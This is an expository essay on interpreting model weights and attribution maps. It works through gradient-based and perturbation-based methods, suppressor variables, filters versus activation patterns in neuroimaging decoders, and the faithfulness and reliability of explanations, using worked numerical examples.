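# Whether learned weights and attribution maps show what a deep network uses

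## How weights and attribution maps are read, and what "use" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the voltage at each sensor on a scalp, or the entries in a patient's file. Its output is a prediction, such as the probability that the photograph contains a dog. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over many examples until f(x), the output for input x, is close to the known answer y. Ideally, the output is also close to the correct answer for inputs outside the training set. Deep networks chain many such functions, called layers, and may contain billions of weights. A person reading through the weights would learn almost nothing about why the network classified one photograph as a dog and another as something else.

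People want to know which signals drive a model's predictions. A radiologist may wonder whether a cancer diagnosis rests on the tissue or on a mark in the corner of the scan. If the model is simple, or has a simple layer at one end, people read the weights and take a large weight on a sensor as a sign that the sensor matters. They often read attention weights, which many networks use to average parts of their input, in the same way. If the model is too complex for that, they compute an attribution map, which gives each input feature, such as a pixel or sensor, a score meant to measure how much it mattered to a prediction. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map laid over the picture.

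### The main ways of scoring inputs

The oldest of the common maps grew out of reading weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear score, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it well, and the slopes of that function can stand in for the weights. These slopes make up the gradient, and each is the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes a little and the rest stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the steepest slopes to lie on the object. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", although the gradient is only a rate of change at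 one point.

The gradient can also miss a feature that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which compares the input with a baseline that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the variable gets a score of 1.

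Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole score has been assigned to the inputs. Grad-CAM stops earlier, usually at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer's output is a stack of coarse grids, or channels, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel to get that channel's weight, takes the weighted sum of the channels, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry heat map, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

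The remaining methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time with a neutral value and records how far the output falls. LIME switches many random combinations of parts on and off, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to combinations close to the original input. The coefficients of that model are the scores. Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a joint payoff among players, which here are the features. To compute them, one adds the features in some order, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. With d features this takes 2^d evaluations, so in practice people estimate the values by sampling.

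The methods frequently disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement arises even when no one has made an error. Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature one half from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives everything to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0), because only x₂ has changed.

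### What the maps return on a linear model

On a linear model the disagreements mostly vanish, and the kinship between maps and weights is easy to see. Take

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to feature i is wᵢ for every input, so a gradient map shows the model's weights. A common variant, gradient times input, gives wᵢxᵢ for each feature, and these terms add up to f(x).

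The gradient and gradient times input can rank features in opposite order. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. If the person has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input is 105,000 for the first and 10,000 for the second. The gradient is the right measure for deciding where to invest more money, while gradient times input is the right one for explaining how much each investment contributes to the predicted total.

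In a linear model the slope is constant along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so integrated gradients returns wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With a baseline of zero, that is wᵢxᵢ again. Occlusion that sets xᵢ to zero removes the term wᵢxᵢ. The Shapley calculation gives the same answer, because the order in which features are added to a sum doesn't change what each contributes, and so does LRP. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives the more general result that any method satisfying completeness and two other widely accepted requirements must return gradient times input when the model is linear. For deep networks, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the looser observation that all the usual methods rely on a linear model at some point to be interpretable.

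If people misread the weights of a linear model, a more elaborate attribution map will not correct the mistake. Nearly all attribution calculations use only the function and one input, sometimes with a baseline, and leave out how the features vary together in the data.

### Three questions behind "use"

When someone asks what a model uses, they may have any of three things in mind.

In the sense of *dependence*, a network uses a feature if its output changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. This is a property of the function, so anyone who has the weights can determine it without any patient data or photographs. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' requirements for attribution methods is that a feature the function does not depend on must get a score of zero.

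A feature carries *information* if it is, by itself, statistically related to the target. This is a fact about the data and doesn't depend on any trained model. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that most purposes for which people consult attribution maps, including scientific discovery and finding something to treat, require knowing whether a feature carries information in this sense.

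"Use" can mean *loss*, or how much worse the prediction would be if the feature were not available. This depends on the function the network computes, the data, and what we decide "not available" means.

Haufe and colleagues sketch a medical case in which the answers come apart. A disease goes with raised blood pressure and has nothing to do with age, but healthy blood pressure rises with age. Some invented numbers make it concrete. A clinic sees 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds in equal numbers, and half of each group has the disease. Healthy pressure is 120 at forty and 140 at eighty, and the disease adds 20. A good model is

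score = pressure − 0.5 × age − 100,

which comes to 0 for every healthy patient and 20 for every sick one.

Age has a weight of −0.5 in the score. Age alone carries no information about the disease, since half the patients at each age are ill. It helps because a pressure of 140 can belong to either a sick 40-year-old or a healthy 80-year-old, and only age distinguishes them. Half of all patients have that reading, so a doctor who knew only the pressure would have to guess for them and would diagnose three in four patients correctly overall, while the model diagnoses all of them correctly. Age is therefore a suppressor variable, a feature that has no association with the target but helps by cancelling noise in another feature.

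The model uses age to remove the effect of age from its scores. The finished scores are 0 and 20 in both age groups, so nobody could guess a patient's age from them. Haufe and colleagues take cases like this as grounds for doubting that "using a feature" has a settled meaning, and their doubt seems reasonable.

The opposite pattern is just as easy to produce. Suppose a nurse takes the blood pressure twice, gets the same figure both times, and enters both in the file, but the formula contains only the first. The second reading carries as much information about the disease as the first, but removing it would not change the score.

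Loss needs more care than the other two, because a fixed formula needs a value for every input, so a removed input has to be replaced with something. Take a sick 80-year-old with a pressure of 160 and a score of 20, and remove the age. One option is to try every age in the clinic, regardless of the pressure. Age 80 gives a score of 20 and age 40 gives 40, so the average is 30. But no 40-year-old in this clinic has a pressure of 160. If one tries only ages that occur with that pressure, the score stays at 20, and removing the age makes no difference for this patient. Sarpong and Commey call the first an interventional value and the second a conditional value, and note that the two agree only when the features are independent. A third option is to train a new model without the feature. If the formula had averaged the nurse's two readings, a new one based on a single reading would do just as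 well, although the old formula depends on both.

### Why a convincing picture is not enough

An explanation, such as an attribution map, is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and *plausible* to the extent that it matches what people expect to see. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two. They argued that human judgement of a map can measure only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness by eye would not need the map. Showing that people work better with an explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to distrust the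 model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

A viewer who finds a heat map convincing has compared it with where they think the evidence should be. That is a belief about information, such as where the cow is in a photograph, and it would be the same whatever network produced the map, whereas dependence and loss are specific to each network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that a network may recognise cows by the grass, or a car by the road under it. A map that correctly marked the road would then score worse against a box that a person had drawn around the car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, advises confirming the areas marked by class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, with a higher-resolution method or, where they exist,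 with pathologists' annotations. This is sensible, but agreement with the annotations shows only that the map is plausible.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured how far a network's attribution maps can diverge from its behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and added a cue that matched the correct label: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then trained networks using several methods intended to reduce reliance on the cue. Two methods penalised the network during training when its gradient map highlighted areas outside the garment. These raised the share of the map that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy on images with a randomly assigned cue by at most 1.6 points. Training on cut-out garments, which removes the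 background without constraining the map, improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the maps less. The images are artificial and the cues are cruder than most real ones, but the experiment is a persuasive demonstration that attribution maps can be improved without changing the network's behaviour much.

To test a map against the model itself, researchers mostly use perturbation tests, which remove, replace or restore parts of the input or network and measure the change in output. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the pixels in the same order, and records how quickly the output rises.

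Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced the deletion and insertion tests under those names, recognized their main weakness from the start. The network may respond to the strangeness of a half-erased image. For example, if an oval patch is restored on a plain grey canvas, a classifier may well label it a balloon.

Such tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, a spam filter might add 0.6 to a message's score if it contains "prize", "winner" or both, and 0.4 if it contains "urgent". Suppose a message contains all three words, and one explanation highlights "prize" while another highlights "urgent". Keeping only the highlighted word favours "prize", which preserves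 0.6 of the score against 0.4 for "urgent". Deleting only the highlighted word favours "urgent", because removing it lowers the score by 0.4, while removing "prize" changes nothing as long as "winner" is there. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness in general does not settle such choices, and that whoever runs the test has to justify them by what the explanation is for.

Even a well-chosen deletion test measures only how much worse predictions become when a feature is removed. Haufe and colleagues note that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so a map that gives it a high score will look faithful. In the clinic example, a map that gives age a high score would rightly pass the test, because without age the diagnosis is wrong for one patient in four. But a doctor would be mistaken to conclude from this map that the disease is more common, or less common, in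 older people.

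## A two-channel linear decoder: extraction filters and activation patterns

Brain researchers can make the same mistake with decoders as the doctor in the clinic example. A decoder is a model that predicts what a person saw, did or intended from recordings of their brain activity. Each recording has many channels, which may be electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or small cubes of brain tissue called voxels (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI). A linear decoder has one weight per channel, and these weights, plotted on a drawing of the head, look like a map of the brain areas involved.

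Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that such a map can mislead, because a channel with no trace of the signal can have a large weight and one that picks up the signal can have a small weight. They warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

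### A channel that contains only noise

Their first example has two channels. The signal of interest, s, might be whether the person is moving a hand, and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The first channel picks up both, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first gives the signal s exactly, so the best decoder has weights w = (1, −1). The two weights have equal magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

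In this decoder x₂ is a suppressor variable, as age was in the clinic. A suppressor is independent of the target on its own, but not once we know the other features. We can't infer anything about s from x₂ alone, but if we also know that x₁ is 5, we can work out s from x₂.

Even the sign of a weight can mislead. If the second channel also picked up half the signal, so that x₂ = 0.5s + d, the weights (2, −2) would recover s. The weight on x₂ would be negative, although x₂ rises with the signal. Weights on different time points can mislead too. A decoder that detects the response to a sound may subtract the activity before the sound from the activity after it, which puts a large weight on a period when the brain could not yet have responded.

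In the second example of Haufe and colleagues the noise does not cancel completely. The decoder has to tell apart two classes, say imagined movements of the left and right hand. The average reading is (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only x₁ differs between them. Around these averages the readings scatter in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

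The scatter has a variance of 1.02 in x₁ and 0.15 in x₂. The covariance is −0.30, so when one channel is high by chance, the other tends to be low.

For data of this kind the best possible classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class averages, which is (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

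w ∝ (1/0.063) · [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] · (3, 0) ∝ (0.15, 0.30) ∝ (1, 2).

The trained decoder correctly gives x₂, which doesn't distinguish the classes, twice the weight of x₁, which does, because x₂ helps cancel the noise in x₁. When x₁ is too high by chance, x₂ is usually a little low, so adding 2x₂ offsets part of the error. The variance of the noise falls from 1.02 for x₁ alone to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42 for x₁ + 2x₂, while the gap between the classes stays at 3. This reduces errors from about 7% of trials to about 1%.

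In the data that Haufe and colleagues drew from this model, the class label correlated at 0.83 with x₁, 0.04 with x₂ and 0.92 with the decoder's output. The 0.04 is sampling noise, since the true correlation with x₂ is zero.

### From filter to pattern

The weights show how to get the signal out of the data. To learn where the signal is in the data, one needs a model that runs the other way. Haufe and colleagues call a decoder a backward model, because it computes the signal from the data:

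ŝ = Wᵀx.

Here x is the list of channel readings, ŝ is the list of recovered signals, and each column of W is the extraction filter for one signal. A forward model expresses the data as the product of the signals plus noise:

x = Aŝ + ε.

Each column of A is an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign with which one signal appears in each channel.

Getting from W to A takes a few lines of algebra. First subtract the averages, so that every variable has a mean of zero. Then multiply the forward model on the right by ŝᵀ and average over samples, writing E for the average and Σŝ for the covariance matrix of the recovered signals:

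E[xŝᵀ] = AΣŝ + E[εŝᵀ].

Now assume that the noise is uncorrelated with the recovered signals, which makes the last term zero. Because the decoder is linear, ŝᵀ equals xᵀW, so the left side is E[xxᵀ]W, or ΣxW, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the channels. This leaves ΣxW = AΣŝ. If no recovered signal is a weighted sum of the others (which requires W to have full rank), Σŝ has an inverse, and

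A = ΣxWΣŝ⁻¹.

For a single signal, the activation pattern's entry for channel i is Cov(xᵢ, ŝ)/Var(ŝ), the slope of a line that predicts the channel from the decoder's output.

In the Gaussian example, Σx has to include the difference between the classes as well as the scatter within them, so its first entry is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. With w = (1, 2),

Σxw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0).

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). Unlike the filter, which has a large weight on x₂, the pattern correctly places the class difference in x₁ alone. The filter and pattern would be proportional if the channels were uncorrelated and had equal variances, which is almost never true of real brain recordings.

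Ordinary least squares, of which LDA is a special case, gives the weights w = Σx⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the known target, so multiplying them by Σx gives back Cov(x, y). Haufe and colleagues point out that one could find the same pattern without a decoder, by computing the covariance of each channel with the target. Multiplying by Σx is useful when the target is unknown, as when an algorithm separates a recording into unlabelled sources, or when the training method is not plain least squares.

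### When the assumptions fail

The forward model is linear, so the pattern can miss a channel that depends on the signal non-linearly. Suppose x₁ = s and x₂ = s², with s symmetric around zero. The covariance of s² with s is zero, so the pattern's entry for x₂ is zero even though s determines x₂ completely. A non-linear decoder has no W to put into the formula. One can still fit a line from its output to each channel, but this gives only a linear summary of the model, and extending patterns to non-linear networks takes more work.

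If two recovered signals are copies of each other, Σŝ has no inverse, and any division of a channel's activity between the two fits equally well.

The pattern A also assumes that the noise is uncorrelated with the signal. Haufe and colleagues prove that for every linear decoder there is exactly one A that leaves the remainder uncorrelated with the recovered signal, so this condition can always be met. But a researcher usually wants to know about the real signal, and real disturbances may be correlated with it. For example, a person may tense their jaw slightly more often when moving the right hand. Suppose the movement signal has a standard deviation of 1, a brain channel has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the movement, and a jaw-muscle channel has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.1. The covariances with the movement are then 0.9 for the brain channel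 and 1.0 for the muscle channel, so the muscle gets the larger entry in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues suggest looking at correlations in such cases, because they do not grow with the size of the artefact.

Channel-by-channel correlation can understate the signal in channels with a strong disturbance, as the paper's simulations show. The simulations used 64 channels in a square grid, with the signal in the upper and lower left corners and a much stronger disturbance in the upper left and upper right. Over 100 datasets, the filters of three logistic regression decoders correlated only moderately with the true pattern, at 0.44 without a penalty on the weights and 0.65 and 0.76 with two common penalties. The patterns computed from the same filters reached 0.96 to 0.99. Channel-by-channel covariance did about as well, but channel-by-channel correlation reached only 0.87 because the disturbance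 hid the signal in the upper left corner.

All the filters had large weights in the upper right, where there was no signal. These weights recurred across datasets, so a significance test would have found them to be nonzero. That would not have shown that the upper right contained signal, because a suppressor's true weight is also nonzero.

A forward model with several signals can have the original problem too. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) note that a feature's weight depends on which other features are in the model, in forward models as well as decoders. Suppose a voxel responds only to faces, and a researcher describes each picture by two numbers: f₁, the count of faces and animals together, and f₂, the count of animals. If animals appear independently of faces, f₂ is unrelated to the voxel's activity, but the best forward model is still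 f₁ − f₂, which gives f₂ a weight of −1. This is the same problem as in the heartbeat example, with descriptions of pictures in place of channels. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting only a model's prediction accuracy, and locating information by testing small regions of the brain one at a time. That is safer, but it doesn't explain how a large decoder combines its inputs.

### A decoder that leaves noise in its output

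A pattern describes the signal that the decoder recovered, which may not be the signal the researcher had in mind. When data are scarce, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, a practice called regularisation, so that the decoder does not fit accidents of the sample. Take the heartbeat example again, with s and d independent and each with a variance of 1. A common penalty, called ridge, can shrink the second weight relative to the first until they stand in the ratio 1 to −0.5. With w = (1, −0.5) the output is

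ŝ = (s + d) − 0.5d = s + 0.5d.

Halving the weight on x₂ leaves half of the heartbeat in the output. The output's covariance is 1.5 with x₁ and 0.5 with x₂, and its variance is 1.25, so the pattern is (1.2, 0.4). Halving the weight has therefore raised the pattern's entry for x₂ from 0 to 0.4.

The pattern correctly describes the output, which does contain some of the heartbeat, and is wrong only as a map of s. Haufe and colleagues advise reading a pattern together with the decoder's accuracy on new data, since a poorly recovered signal gives a poor pattern. This helps when the contamination is heavy. If the heartbeat had three times the standard deviation, the same weights would give the two channels nearly equal entries in the pattern, but the output's correlation with s would be only 0.55, low enough that a researcher should doubt the pattern. In the milder case the correlation is 0.89,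 and most people would think the decoder was good. If the target is known, its covariance with each channel is also worth computing, and here it is (1, 0).

### A channel that the decoder does not need

The opposite mistake is possible even when the decoder is perfect. Let the first channel record the signal cleanly and the second record it with independent noise n:

x₁ = s
x₂ = s + n

The best decoder is w = (1, 0), because x₂ adds no information beyond x₁. The decoder's output is s, and the covariance of each channel with s is the variance of s, so the pattern is (1, 1). All the assumptions hold, and the pattern correctly shows that the signal is equally strong in both channels. But removing the second channel would not change any prediction. Like the nurse's second blood-pressure reading, it carries information that the decoder doesn't use.

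The pattern therefore shows where the recovered signal is present, while the filter shows which channels the output changes with. To find which channels a linear decoder uses, the weights are the right place to look. Researchers disagree about whether a map that gives credit to a suppressor is wrong.

The two examples also show why forcing most weights to zero does not locate a signal. The filter (1, 0) gives no weight to the second channel, even though both channels contain the signal. In the other example only one channel contains the signal, but the filter (1, −1) uses both. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when two voxels carry the same information, a method that favours zero weights may pick one of them arbitrarily.

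The two questions are easily confused in applied work. The fMRI study *Distributed neural representations of conditioned threat in the human brain* describes the transformed weights as more reliable than the raw weights for judging each voxel's contribution to the decoding. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* applies the transformation to find the features "most relevant to model prediction". That description is right if it means the features most strongly associated with the predictions, but the noisy second channel is a counterexample if it means the features the predictions depend on.

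### How often large weights mislead

These examples show what can happen, but not how often. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the cases Haufe and colleagues chose had weak signals. They took recordings from 38 usable electrodes inside the skull of one epilepsy patient at rest, and invented an experiment with two conditions. They added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, on as few as 2 channels or as many as all 38, at 1 to 8 times the strength of the noise. The background was real, but they knew exactly which channels contained the signal.

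Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two kinds of classifier, a standard support vector machine and one that favours using few channels. On average, the channel weights resembled the added signal fairly well, with a cosine similarity (1 for maps of identical shape) of 0.84 for the standard classifier and 0.72 for the other. Channels without the signal sometimes got weight, mainly when the signal was weak, but they seldom ranked among the ten highest. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, in this case when the signal was strong. They conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, but concede that it is hard to tell for which real datasets this holds.

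This is useful evidence against the idea that every weight map is meaningless, but I would not rely on it heavily. The recordings came from a single patient, and the experiment did not vary the correlation between the channels' noise, which gives a suppressor its weight. The choice of classifier may also matter. In the Gaussian example, a stronger signal would move the classes further apart but leave the LDA weights at (1, 2). By contrast, a support vector machine puts its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the classes. When the classes are far apart, that gap runs almost straight from one to the other, so its weights resemble the signal.

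### What the models allow one to conclude about causes

The surgeon wants to know what would happen if a piece of tissue were removed. This is a causal question, and even a correct pattern may not answer it. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. In their framework, one thing causes another if setting the first from outside changes the distribution of the second.

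A channel is relevant in a forward model if it is associated with the experimental condition on its own, and in a backward model if it still helps predict the condition when all the other channels are known. The conclusions we can draw from a channel's relevance depend on whether the condition is a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity and which the experimenter can assign at random, or a response, which comes after it.

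| Associated with the condition on its own | Helps when the other channels are known | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The channel is an effect of the stimulus | The channel may be a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | It is an indirect effect, by way of other channels | It is not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | It is not an effect, but provides context | It is not a cause, but provides context |
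| No | No | It is neither an effect nor context | It is neither a cause nor context |

A suppressor belongs in the third row. Weichwald and colleagues prefer to say that it provides "brain state context", and regard the backward model's ability to find such channels as an advantage. But a backward model alone cannot establish causal relationships. If a stimulus and channel 2 both affect channel 1, then channel 2 helps the decoder without being an effect of the stimulus. If the stimulus affects channel 1 and channel 1 affects channel 2, then channel 2 is an effect of the stimulus, but the decoder doesn't need it.

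A forward model supports stronger causal conclusions about stimuli than about responses, because randomly assigning the stimuli rules out a hidden common cause. With responses, it can only rule out causes. The surgeon's question concerns responses, since the tissue's activity comes before the movement or word the surgeon wants to preserve. A channel may have a large entry in the pattern because it drives the movement, or because some unrecorded region drives both the channel and the movement.

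Using the two models together can reveal more than using either alone. Weichwald and colleagues recorded EEG from 18 men while a screen instructed them to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Comparing the models suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the movement areas, the visual areas or both. It seemed to affect rhythms in some higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, only indirectly, through other brain activity.

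These rules assume that any independence between variables in the data comes from the causal structure. That assumption can fail for the noisy second channel. Suppose both channels pick up the stimulus directly and neither influences the other. Because x₁ already gives the stimulus perfectly, x₂ adds no information, and the second row of the table would wrongly classify x₂ as an indirect effect. In a limited sample, the same error could occur if x₁ gave the stimulus very accurately but not perfectly.

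### Whether the weights come out the same twice

A map of weights is of little use if training on a second group of people would produce a different one. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, tested how well weights replicate, using brain scans of healthy young adults. Their models predicted scores on tests of intelligence and general cognition from 70,500 connections, each a correlation between the activity of two brain regions. Tian and Zalesky repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves, trained a model on each half, and compared the weights by their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none.

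Average agreement for the raw weights stayed below 0.3 with every method. Turning the weights into patterns raised the average agreement but made it more variable. For ridge regression predicting vocabulary, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.36, while its standard deviation across splits rose from 0.04 to 0.18. Tian and Zalesky also found that comparing weights between the rounds of a cross-validation, a common shortcut, makes the weights look more reliable than they are. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on nine tenths of the people, so any two models share eight ninths of their training data.

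Larger samples rescue the patterns but not the raw weights. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, used scans of 5,260 children and 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. With about 2,630 children in each half, they found these average agreements for kernel ridge regression, a relative of ridge regression:

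| Measures | Raw weights | Patterns | Each connection tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Personality | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Mental health | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Patterns from samples of 200 children were more reliable than raw weights from the full halves. Patterns from different types of model trained on the same children also agreed well, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.97.

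The pattern for cognition may be wrong despite its agreement of 0.75. The models behind it predicted poorly, with an average correlation of 0.16 between predicted and actual scores. And since plain least squares would give back the covariance of each connection with the score, much of the patterns' advantage over separate tests probably comes from regularisation, which makes the result more stable but adds some bias. The bias matters because, as Chen and colleagues show, the expected squared error of an importance map is the variation from sample to sample plus the squared distance between the average map and the true one. Reliability reflects only the variation. With unlimited data, the decoder that left half the heartbeat in its output would return the pattern (1.2, 0.4) every time, even though x₂ contains none of the signal.

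## A two-feature classifier: whether credit to an uninformative feature is an error

Some researchers think an attribution map is mistaken if it gives a high score to a suppressor, such as the heartbeat channel or the patient's age. Others think the map describes the model correctly and that its readers draw the wrong conclusion. It helps to have an example simple enough to work out by hand what each method returns, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, provide one. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

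### A suppressor with the larger weight

The data have the same form as the Gaussian readings for left and right hand movements:

X = aZ + H, with a = (1, 0).

The class Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target Y is Z itself. The noise H is Gaussian, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two features and correlation c between them. The vector a is (1, 0), so X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂, and X₂ is independent of the class.

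The best possible classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and picks the class by the sign of the result. Its weights are

w₁ = α, w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂,

where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²) scales them to a total length of 1. The ratio c·s₁/s₂ is the slope of the line that best predicts H₁ from H₂, so the classifier subtracts the predicted noise from X₁.

If s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the slope is 0.8 × 1/0.6 = 4/3, α is 0.6, and the weights are (0.6, −0.8). The best classifier is right 84% of the time with X₁ alone, 50% with X₂ alone, and 95% with both. The uninformative feature, X₂, has the larger weight in absolute value, so keeping only the top-ranked feature would keep the wrong one.

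### Which methods give the suppressor credit

Suppose the class is +1 and the noise has pushed both features up by one standard deviation. Then x = (2, 0.6), and the score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.72. The methods that Wilming and colleagues analyse give these results for the example:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients from zero | 1.20 | −0.48 |
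| Shapley values, interventional | 1.20 | −0.48 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.43 | 0.58 |
| Rise in squared error after setting the weight to zero | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values | 1.66 | 0.46 |
| Activation pattern | 1.67 | 0 |

LIME belongs in the first row because, when the model is linear, the coefficients LIME fits are roughly proportional to the model's weights. The table's numbers for integrated gradients use the standard definition. Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs, but x₂ gets credit under both. The fifth row is a counterfactual explanation, which finds the nearest input that would change the decision. Here, that input differs from the original more in the uninformative feature than in the informative one.

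The activation pattern gives x₂ a value of zero, because the classifier has removed from its output everything that varied with x₂. Two other methods also give x₂ no credit. An M-plot, which shows the average output among cases that actually have a given value of x₂, is flat. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which is the standard deviation of that average, is zero. A partial dependence plot also shows an average output, but it sets x₂ to the given value in every case, regardless of x₁, and its line has a slope of −0.8.

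The Shapley value of x₂ depends on the value function, the rule for what a set of features is worth when the others are unknown. With two features, it is the average of what x₂ adds when it comes first and what it adds when x₁ is already known. Under the interventional rule, which ignores how the features vary together, x₂ adds −0.48 both times. Under the conditional rule, x₂ adds nothing when it comes first, because the output is unrelated to it. When x₁ = 2 is already known, the expected output is 0.80, and learning that x₂ = 0.6 lowers it to 0.72. The Shapley value is therefore −0.04, the average of 0 and −0.08.

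The conditional rule doesn't always give the suppressor less credit than the interventional rule does. If x₂ were at its average value of 0, its interventional score would be 0 and its conditional score would be 0.20. The conditional score would be positive because an average x₂ makes it less likely that noise inflated x₁.

Wilming and colleagues also consider R², the share of the target's variance that the features explain. One shortcut scores each feature by multiplying its weight by its correlation with the target, so x₂, whose correlation is zero, scores zero. Training a separate model on each set of features gives x₂ credit again. R² rises from 0.50 with x₁ alone to 0.74 with both features, and x₂ receives half of the rise, 0.12.

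Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to these methods' use of the statistics of the data. That is only part of the explanation, because conditional Shapley values use them too. The methods that return zero relate x₂ to the output or the target without holding x₁ fixed. Half of the conditional Shapley calculation measures what x₂ adds once x₁ is known, which is when a suppressor helps.

Deletion and shuffling both give the suppressor credit because, as in the clinic example, predictions get worse without it. Setting the weight of x₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 95% to 84%. Shuffling the values of x₂ among the cases lowers it further, to 78%, because the classifier then subtracts another case's noise and adds to the error it was meant to remove. That accuracy is worse than x₁ achieves alone, and the squared error rises by twice as much as under deletion.

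### The statistical association property

In the paper that contains the clinic example, Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement that most of these methods fail. A method has the *statistical association property* if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. A method could meet this requirement while overlooking associated features, or even by producing a blank map, so they call the property necessary but not sufficient. They argue that people rely on it, usually without saying so, whenever they use attributions to diagnose a model, make a scientific discovery or choose an intervention.

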